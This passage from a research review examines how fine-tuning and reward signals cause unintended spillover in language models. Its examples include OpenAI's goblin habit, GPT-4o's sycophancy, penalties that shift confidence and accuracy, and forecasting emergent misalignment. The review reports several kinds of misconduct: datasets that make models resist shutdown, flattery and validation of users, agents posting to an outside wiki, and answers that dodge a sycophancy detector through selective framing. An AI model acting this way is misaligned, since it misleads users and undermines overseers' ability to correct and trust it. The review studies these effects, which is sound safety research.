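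Fine-tuning tended to move Qwen3.5-9B back towards its state before post-training. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the chat model. Part of this correlation could be an artefact, since scores near the end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle, but it was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for each trait's starting level. Plausibly, a little fine-tuning on almost anything undoes some of what post-training instilled, such as refusing harmful requests and attending to the user.

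The neutral datasets produced only a fifth to a third of the drift on the three traits in the table. The rest must come from something the trait datasets share and the neutral ones lack. The battery contains many unpleasant traits, such as narcissism, spitefulness and power-seeking, and an average over runs that teach them will include some of their real effects. Drift therefore probably overstates what fine-tuning does by itself, and the neutral runs are the cleaner control.

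The same caution applies to any experiment that compares a model only before and after training, such as El and Zou's experiment with sales pitches. Drift also inflates the correlations in the first table. If every run lowers care for the user in every model, that trait will shift in the same direction across models even if the choice of objective makes no difference to it. To measure how well anything predicts the effect of a particular objective, one would first have to subtract each trait's average shift.

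### Is spillover symmetric?

If training for trait A shifts trait B as much as training for B shifts A, developers could train a model to be power-seeking, see which harmless traits rise with it, and avoid rewarding those traits in the real model. Hunter and colleagues tested for this symmetry for that reason. Symmetry also bears on the covariance account, but they did not draw that connection, so what follows is an inference from the theory.

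Under weak optimisation, rewarding responses for their score on A shifts B by β · Cov(A, B). Rewarding them for their score on B shifts A by the same amount, because Cov(B, A) = Cov(A, B), so we would expect symmetry under GRPO. There is no reason to expect it under SFT, where the shift in B depends on everything that distinguishes the examples from the model's own answers.

Consistent with this, the mirrored shift predicted GRPO spillover with a rank correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.63 for the best predictor, GRPO on the other models. For SFT the correlation was 0.18, and some of the asymmetries were large. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12.

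The match is suggestive, but the experiment is an imperfect test of the theory, partly because it standardises the shifts. Suppose trait A's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, trait B's have a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.3, so their covariance is 30. At β = 0.1, rewarding either trait moves the other by 3 points. That is 0.15 standard deviations for B but 0.6 for A, so shifts that are equal in points differ fourfold in standardised units.

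GRPO corrects for this. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that GRPO without clipping and with very large groups multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of the standardised reward. Standardising divides the reward for A by 5 and the reward for B by 20, so the first-order shift, measured in standard deviations, is β times the correlation, or 0.3β, in both directions. In Hunter and colleagues' data the correction can only be partial, because GRPO uses the standard deviation among responses to one prompt, while the researchers converted the scores to log-odds and then divided by a standard deviation computed across prompts and trained models.

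The amount of optimisation also differed between traits. Each GRPO run lasted at most 15 steps and stopped early if the average reward stayed at 0.85 or above for two steps. A trait that the model already showed often would have needed less training than a rare one, so β was not the same in both directions. To address one related problem, Hunter and colleagues dropped cases as uninformative when a trait was already near the end of its scale.

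A more basic difficulty is that each trait had its own questions. The theory concerns the covariance between A and B among responses to the same prompt, but the researchers trained on questions about A and measured B on questions about B. Two traits may go together on one set of questions and not on the other. For example, bolder investment advice may also sound more certain, but answers about a historical date can't vary in how much risk they recommend. The researchers had also removed or rewritten questions whose example answers differed on several unintended traits, which probably weakened the covariances on which the theory depends. Most of the transfer must then have come through shared parameters. The gradient account of transfer through shared parameters also predicts symmetry, since the inner product of two traits' gradients is the same in either order. The GRPO result therefore supports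 that broader account at least as much as it supports the covariance formula.

A better test would reward and measure both traits on the same prompts, with several runs per trait, since Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. It is already fairly clear, however, that making a model power-seeking by SFT will not reliably show developers which harmless traits would make a model power-seeking.

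### Forecasting side effects before training

Emergent misalignment is the extreme case of transfer, and most of the evidence for it comes from SFT. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it express hostile or harmful views on unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict this, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026). The training method can matter as much as the data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), Puri and Prakash used SFT to train two 8-billion-parameter chat models on 1,000 examples of harmful medical or financial advice, after which 1.2–8% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. When they instead used DPO to train the models to prefer the same harmful answers to sound ones, none of 800 answers was misaligned.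 Evidence from reinforcement learning is scarcer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded reasoning models for incorrect answers and found significant misalignment in many domains, especially in models without safety training. Puri and Prakash also cite a 2026 experiment by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which GRPO produced stronger misalignment than SFT on the same number of samples, but only after a short warm-up by SFT.

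Several groups have since tried to forecast such effects from the training data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the model, before any fine-tuning, on each training example and record its hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer) at the last token. They average these states over the dataset and add a multiple of the average to the model's hidden states while it answers test questions. If the altered model starts to favour pandas, they predict that fine-tuning on the data will have the same effect. This takes about a fifth of the computing time of training.

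The main test used datasets that other researchers' methods had biased towards a particular target without visibly mentioning it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

| Object of the bias | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
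| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method came close in two cases, greatly underestimated the third and predicted the wrong direction for the fourth. Wang and colleagues reported the best result over a range of multipliers, but someone making a real forecast would not know which multiplier to trust. With eight training examples, raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 lowered the prediction for Reagan from 21% to 2.4%, and the model's output began to break down at 3.

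Another way to predict the shifts is to have a language model read the data. Given Hunter and colleagues' questions and scoring rules but no results, Claude Opus 5.5 made forecasts that correlated at 0.35 with the shifts under SFT. Instructions to reason from a particular theory of generalisation made little difference. The trained models' forecasts about themselves had a lower correlation, 0.24, and so gave no sign of privileged access to their own training.

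*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether SFT on a dataset will make a model choose the misaligned option more often in multiple-choice scenarios. To control for drift, an increase counts only if it exceeds the model's increase after fine-tuning on benign data. A forecaster's score is how often it gives a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Frontier models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448.

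Their own system reached 0.801. An AI auditor searches the whole dataset for corrupting patterns, and a second model rates how coherently these patterns push towards each failure. A simple regression then combines four numbers: the rating for the failure being predicted, the highest rating for any failure, how often the predicted failure emerged in earlier training runs, and how often the model already shows it before training. Of the two ratings, the regression relies almost entirely on the highest one. The system is therefore better at recognising data that will cause some failure than at predicting from the data which failure it will cause.

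When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases nearly as well (0.785), but its probabilities were poor, with a mean squared error of 0.206 compared with 0.134 for the regression. Always predicting 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which failures emerged, would have given an error of about 0.17. The whole benchmark uses SFT on about 1,000 examples, so its results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

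Forecasters could also learn from many more examples of data with surprising effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for datasets that read like ordinary training data but induce an unrelated behaviour. In one of their methods, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets, generates about 150 question-and-answer pairs from each, fine-tunes a small model on them and repeatedly revises the most promising descriptions. With this and three other methods, they collected 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and writing as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

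Ye and colleagues then showed 64 of the datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked them to pick which of the eight behaviours each would induce. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets induce several of the behaviours and any of those counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but often by answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Giving that answer every time would therefore have scored 67%, more than the researchers did. When only the behaviour that the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

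The prevalence of resistance to shutdown looks like another case of drift. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on their data makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the untrained model often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. They compared each trained model only with the untrained one, not with a model trained on neutral data, so some of the side effects in the collection may have little to do with the particular dataset.

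Many of the effects nevertheless carry over to other models. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the intended behaviour in all five. This agrees with Hunter and colleagues' finding that the same training on another model is the best predictor. But the share was 53% among datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors had guessed, compared with 84% among those the auditors had predicted correctly. Some effects also failed to reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again, which no forecast based on the data alone could have anticipated.

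All these forecasts concern SFT, where the model learns to imitate the answers in the data. A forecast for preference training has to compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) make this comparison with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used to describe human preferences. They test which of its features differ significantly between the two sets of answers, and treat each of those features as something the model might learn. In Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, they found signs that training would weaken a model's safeguards and encourage sycophancy. A model trained on Dolci was easier to talk out of its safety rules than the SFT model it started from. The method gives the likely direction of each change but not its size.

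## Reports from deployed systems

Researchers running an experiment choose an objective and then look for its side effects, but a company with a deployed chatbot often notices a side effect first and then has to work out which objective caused it. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations. In one case ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and in the other it flattered people so much that the company withdrew the model within days.

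### The goblin habit

ChatGPT's users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, for which the system prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who used playful language to deflate pretension. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage this style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the signal gave particularly high scores to metaphors about creatures, which the company had not intended.

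OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so a team checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few responses containing "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI traced the cause only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

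The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. A prompt that asks for playful language could increase goblin mentions without any training, so this difference alone does not show that the reward was responsible.

OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using its coding agent Codex to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out among the signals because it favoured the responses with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

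This comparison estimates the reward gap within each task, as the covariance account requires, and a positive gap predicts that creature words will spread under the Nerdy prompt. But 76.2% is a share of datasets, and OpenAI did not publish the size of the gap or how often the words appeared before training, so we can't tell whether the reward was strong enough to produce the whole rise. OpenAI also already knew that mentions of goblins had increased when it looked for a signal that favoured them. The search could have found nothing, so the result is evidence, though weaker than a prediction made in advance.

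### Spread to other prompts and the data loop

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet it found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. The covariance formula applies to one prompt at a time, so it does not explain the rise in samples without the prompt.

Shared parameters could explain why goblin mentions also increased without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose that training adds 1.6 to the log-odds of mentioning a goblin, whatever the prompt, which multiplies the odds by about five. If 1% of answers mentioned goblins with the Nerdy prompt and 0.01% without it, the rates would rise to 4.8% and 0.05%. The relative increases are almost equal, although the absolute increases differ about a hundredfold. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, but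 it did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether goblin mentions increased anyway.

The habit may also have spread through training data, since developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, the model mentions them more often, and fine-tuning on its answers reinforces the habit. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

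A model trained to imitate a random sample of its own answers to the same prompts will, on average, show the habit as often as before. The rate rises if developers keep only the answers with the highest rewards, or if they use answers written under one prompt to teach the model's behaviour under another. If 5% of the examples meant to teach an ordinary style came from the Nerdy personality, then at the 78-fold ratio in ChatGPT's traffic, goblins would be almost five times as common in these examples as in ordinary answers. OpenAI has not said how it selected the reused outputs or whether it kept the Nerdy prompt with them.

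Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach small open models the same habit of mentioning goblins under various system prompts. A model trained under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt mentioned goblins an average of 62 percentage points more often under that line than elsewhere. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins after different kinds of training, averaged over three persona prompts.

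| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without a system prompt, then under the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona prompt therefore barely changed behaviour in other contexts, unless the model had already learned the habit as part of its default behaviour, in which case the habit increased everywhere. If reused outputs had taught OpenAI's models to mention goblins by default, later training on the Nerdy persona could have spread the habit further. The analogy is loose, because Zhao and colleagues trained on examples that all mentioned goblins, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning on many tasks. Hunter and colleagues also found that GRPO and supervised fine-tuning for the same trait have different side effects.

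OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit could continue without that personality's prompt. OpenAI's account does not establish how much of the new rise came from the fine-tuning data and how much from rewards during GPT-5.5's own training.

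As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in its Codex instructions not to mention goblins or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the company had posted the instruction publicly on GitHub. Willison (2026), a software blogger, quoted it on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

Meanwhile, outsiders had tried to confirm the habit. Chatbot Arena's operators published a chart of creature words in their own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them, and said it confirmed the reports. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes them but describes two tests that did not reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. The article presents these results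 as evidence against RLHF as the cause, with a link to OpenAI's explanation added afterwards.

The prompts in those tests were mostly about creatures or fantasy, whereas the habit showed up in metaphors about other subjects. The tests were also small. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten answers will contain no mention of them about 90% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

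In April 2025, OpenAI released an update intended to improve the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such updates combine many small changes, which the company first tests separately. Reinforcement learning then uses several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes to memory and data freshness.

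The updated model was more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before the launch, including those that tested behaviour, had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new version. Users given the new version were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

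OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-launch checks included no test for it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. The company launched the model because users had responded well.

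The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem. Among other things, they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to use as a reward. Better ratings would have shown that the training worked, but not whether flattery caused the improvement.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users complained at once. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

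In a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and compared the longer account that followed to a good postmortem of a service outage. In the longer account, OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

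The covariance account shows how changes that seem harmless separately can cause a problem together. When the reward is a weighted sum of signals, its covariance with sycophancy is the same weighted sum of their covariances. Suppose the primary signal has a covariance of −0.2 with sycophancy, and two changes each move a quarter of the total weight from it to a new signal with a covariance of +0.3. After either change alone, the reward's covariance with sycophancy is 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.3 = −0.075, so training still reduces sycophancy. After both, it is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.05, so training increases sycophancy.

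These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish the covariances or reward gaps for the GPT-4o update, so the evidence that the reward caused the change is weaker than in the goblin case. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update identified one cause, the excessive weight on exchanges that users liked, while OpenAI's own post says that several changes may have contributed.

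The case is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people prefer agreement most strongly when they rate answers to their own prompts, since users who click thumbs-up are rating replies to their own messages. But no one compared these ratings with independent raters' judgments of the same answers.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could comment on a model before its release.

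The model OpenAI restored in the rollback also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which it kept because of its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. Comparing the withdrawn model with its replacement would therefore show only what the last update added.

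### What deployment can and cannot reveal

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. At that scale, a company can measure even rare habits precisely and find habits that no one thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is used in the full range of real situations. The goblin habit is an example, since it was discovered through complaints about something else. It also persisted through several model releases, which an experiment with a single training run could not have shown.

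A developer can also inspect its own rewards and training data. OpenAI, for example, could directly compare the rewards for answers with and without goblins. Outside researchers usually have to compare finished models, which can leave the cause uncertain, as *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) notes of Juzek and Ward's work on overused words.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares two training runs that differ in only one respect. The GPT-4o A/B tests had a control group but compared finished models, so even a test that measured sycophancy could not have separated the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes. For the goblins, OpenAI compared usage before and after a launch, which also picks up changes in who uses ChatGPT and what they ask about.

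The two cases are also a poor guide to how common spillovers are. Goblins and extravagant praise are easy to notice, and users noticed both before OpenAI explained them. A small loss of accuracy, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured when they selected replies for persuasiveness, would attract much less attention.

Companies also decide which problems to disclose. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged not disclosing an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour and included six reports from the previous six months.

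## What happens when the reward is corrected

A developer who knows which reward caused a spillover can change that reward. OpenAI removed the signal that favoured goblins, Movva and colleagues relabelled preference pairs that rewarded unsafe answers, and Wei and colleagues subtracted points for forbidden ways of persuading. Each correction is also an experiment, because it changes how training rewards one behaviour and leaves the rest of the reward alone. The covariance account predicts which other behaviours should change as a result.

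### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising

Shapira and colleagues looked for the least intrusive way to correct sycophancy. They considered every policy that agrees with a user's false claim no more often than the base policy does, and asked which of these is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tilted policy. Their Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one. Training produces it if one subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with the false claim, where

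λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over its correcting responses. Tilting multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies them by e^(−βλ), so at this λ the two factors cancel. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, tilting alone makes agreement rarer, and the penalty is zero.

For small β the penalty is about equal to the reward gap, but under strong optimisation it can be very different. In the earlier example, half of the responses show a behaviour, and 2% of those get a reward of 5 while the rest get 0. The other half always get 0.5, so the reward gap is −0.4. The formula gives no penalty at β = 0.1 but a penalty of 0.87 at β = 1, which brings the behaviour back from 70.5% to 50% of responses. The penalty does not change the mix within that 50%, so the responses with a reward of 5 still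 rise from 1% of the output to 38%.

The same reasoning shows that even the smallest penalty has side effects. The penalty changes only the proportions of agreeing and correcting responses. If it lowers the rate of agreement by 20 percentage points, the mean of any other behaviour moves by 0.2 times the difference between its means in correcting and agreeing responses. For example, if correcting responses are longer on average, the penalty makes answers longer on average.

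The penalty also depends on a detector that recognises agreement during training. Users often imply their views, and a model can support a view by choosing which facts to mention, so Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make mistakes that training may exploit. Suppose a base policy agrees with a false claim in 40% of its answers, openly in 36% and through selective framing in 4%. All agreeing answers score one point more than corrections, and β is 2. Without a penalty, agreement rises to 83%. If the detector recognises only open agreement, the formula gives a penalty of 0.83, which keeps open agreement at 36%. But selective framing rises from 4% to 21%, so total agreement reaches 57% with no change in the rate the detector measures.

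A developer would also have to know which claims are false, since a penalty on all agreement would discourage a model from confirming that the Earth is round. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose one penalty for all prompts with false claims. This penalty keeps average sycophancy at its starting level, but sycophancy can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

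Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues think sycophancy is fairly easy to reduce with a reliable detector. They consider it harder to determine whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the other benefits of preference training than a cruder one does.

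### Why a penalty can create a new shift

A penalty on length shows how a correction can move a behaviour that training had left alone. Let L be a response's length in words and c its expressed confidence on a scale of 0 to 10. Subtracting λ points per word changes the covariance of confidence with reward to

Cov(c, r − λL) = Cov(c, r) − λ · Cov(c, L).

Suppose that confidence has zero covariance with the original reward, so training would not change it at first order. Suppose also that its covariance with length is −20, because the model's more confident answers tend to be shorter. A penalty of 0.006 points per word then gives confidence a covariance of 0 − 0.006 × (−20) = +0.12 with the corrected reward. Training now makes the model sound more confident, although the penalty depends only on length.

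A covariance of zero can also hide a direct reward for confidence. Suppose that confidence has a variance of 1 and that the original reward gives 0.006 points per word and 0.12 points per unit of confidence. The reward for confidence contributes +0.12 to the covariance, and the reward for length contributes −0.12 because long answers are less confident. These contributions cancel, but when the penalty removes the reward for length, the covariance rises to +0.12.

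The developer would also have to subtract 0.12 points per unit of confidence to hold both behaviours steady at first order. But that second penalty shifts everything that covaries with confidence, such as the number of caveats or how often the model corrects a user. Each added penalty holds one listed behaviour steady but can shift others the developer hasn't listed.

### A length penalty in practice

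*Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment much like this example. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of general-purpose prompts, using a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each response's reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
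|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

The third row is the probability that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, and tests for sycophancy found no significant change.

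Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the base model's level. The runs differed only in the penalty, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the changes.

The researchers describe the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, which may be right. Zhou and colleagues and Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour confident answers, and a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words. But the algebra predicts the same first-order rise in confidence whether or not the reward model favours confidence, as long as shorter answers are more confident. Training a model on the length penalty alone, with no reward model, would help separate these explanations. If confidence rose just as much, the rise could be explained without any shift in optimisation pressure.

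Accuracy changed more than confidence did. If the averages for both describe the same questions, the model's overconfidence grew from 24 percentage points to 43, and 15 points of that increase came from the fall in accuracy. The covariance account can also explain this fall, since a penalty on length lowers accuracy if longer answers are more often right. An open-ended answer may give a model room to work towards the right name or date, while a multiple-choice question needs only a letter. That would explain why MMLU scores held up.

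The experiment does not test the formula directly, because the researchers did not measure how confidence and accuracy covaried with length among the base model's answers to each prompt. The optimisation (a β of 50 in the notation used here) and the penalty were also both strong. Cutting 34 tokens gained a response 2.7 points, which on the Bradley-Terry scale would turn an even match into a 94% chance of winning. First-order algebra can suggest the direction of changes this large, but not their size. TriviaQA and MMLU were separate tests, so the changes probably reached them through shared parameters.

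The same researchers found a link between length and sycophancy that makes a similar side effect plausible. They examined 14,375 open-ended responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people who, other users judged, had behaved badly. They controlled for the model and the prompt and found that responses endorsing the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty should favour endorsement. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, it had no clear association with length (15 characters, with a confidence interval that just included zero).

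The GRPO experiment showed no significant change in sycophancy, but this does not contradict the link. The experiment used a single model and measured how often it flipped its answer, not how often it endorsed someone's conduct. The link should also work in reverse. Under Shapira and colleagues' penalty formula, a correction that reduces endorsement by 20 percentage points would lengthen answers by about 25 characters.

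### Telling success from substitution

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The two criteria are whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the mean of any spurious behaviour other than the one being corrected changed. A behaviour is spurious if it makes no difference to true quality once the other measured features of the response are known.

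| True quality | No other spurious behaviour changed | Another spurious behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty falls in the bottom right cell, with TriviaQA accuracy standing in for true quality.

Developers usually evaluate a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses often written by other models. They might check how often the reward model prefers the better response, or whether its scores still correlate with response length. The paper's Theorem 3.9 shows that no such check can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response.

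The proof constructs four cases that are identical on the audit set. It uses three abstract features, which one can think of as length, confidence and correctness, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. True quality is correctness. The reward model adds all three features, and the correction subtracts length. The features are uncorrelated on the audit set. The cases differ only in how length correlates with confidence and correctness among the base policy's responses.

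| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5β | +0.5β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5β | −0.1β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5β | Overcorrection |

Each change is −β times a correlation, as in the penalty algebra. All four cases have the same audit set, the same two reward functions and the same true quality scores, so any statistic computed from them is also the same, but the outcomes range from success to failure.

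"Substitution" is a misleading name for the third case. The reward model wrongly rewards confidence, and the correction makes the policy less confident, which a developer would probably welcome. The case still counts as substitution because the definition includes changes in either direction. This does not weaken the proof, because reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence makes confidence rise and leaves the other steps intact. However, a developer should check the direction of each change as well as the label.

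The theorem also assumes that the audit responses come from a source other than the base policy. The researchers acknowledge that an auditor who uses the base policy's own responses and knows β can estimate all the changes with the reweighting method described earlier. The result therefore agrees with the covariance account, which depends on covariances across the base policy's responses. Public tests such as RewardBench use the same responses for every developer, so they cannot supply those covariances. The paper cites a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

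Tests that check only which of two responses scores higher also miss changes in the reward's scale, which affects training just as β does. A correction can change this scale unintentionally. In one of the paper's examples, removing the reward for length raises the reward's standard deviation by about a quarter, because length had been offsetting the other features. Some behaviours may then shift further simply because optimisation is stronger.

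Theorem 3.10 shows that a developer can always identify the outcome by also measuring the behaviours and true quality in the responses that the two trained policies produce (the policy-induced distribution). The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly those measurements. Applying the result is harder, since it requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious behaviours. With an incomplete list, a developer can rule out substitution only among the listed behaviours.

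The researchers recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two base policies from different families, using best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-N takes less compute, but it ignores the scale of the reward and so would miss changes in scale.

### Published corrections under test

To see whether the gap between audit and training matters in practice, the researchers re-tested two published methods with five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The other, by Fein and colleagues (three of whom also wrote this paper), finds a direction in the reward model's internal representations that tracks the unwanted feature, then removes that direction's contribution.

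On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Huang and colleagues' method reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four most recent reward models penalised length after the correction, and in three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, the four recent ones more than before.

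This can happen because pooled and within-prompt covariance can differ. In the earlier example with a factual question and a hard proof, each extra 100 words earned one more point on either prompt, but the pooled correlation between length and reward was negative. The best-fitting straight line through all the responses falls by 0.88 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it nearly doubles the length bias within each prompt, from 1 point per extra 100 words to 1.88. Subtracting each prompt's mean before fitting the line avoids this error.

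Best-of-N selection gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues' correction lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval with two of the reward models and raised it with two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points with one reward model. Fein and colleagues' method still improved quality with four of the five reward models. The researchers did not track other behaviours in these tests, so they can't say whether the failures were overcorrections or harmful substitutions.

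The choice of audit data can also change what a correction does. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the reward falls with length among short answers and rises with length among long ones. An auditor who measures the slope on short answers gets a negative value, so "removing" it adds a reward for length. In that example, changing only the average length of the audit responses turned a harmful substitution into a contaminated success.

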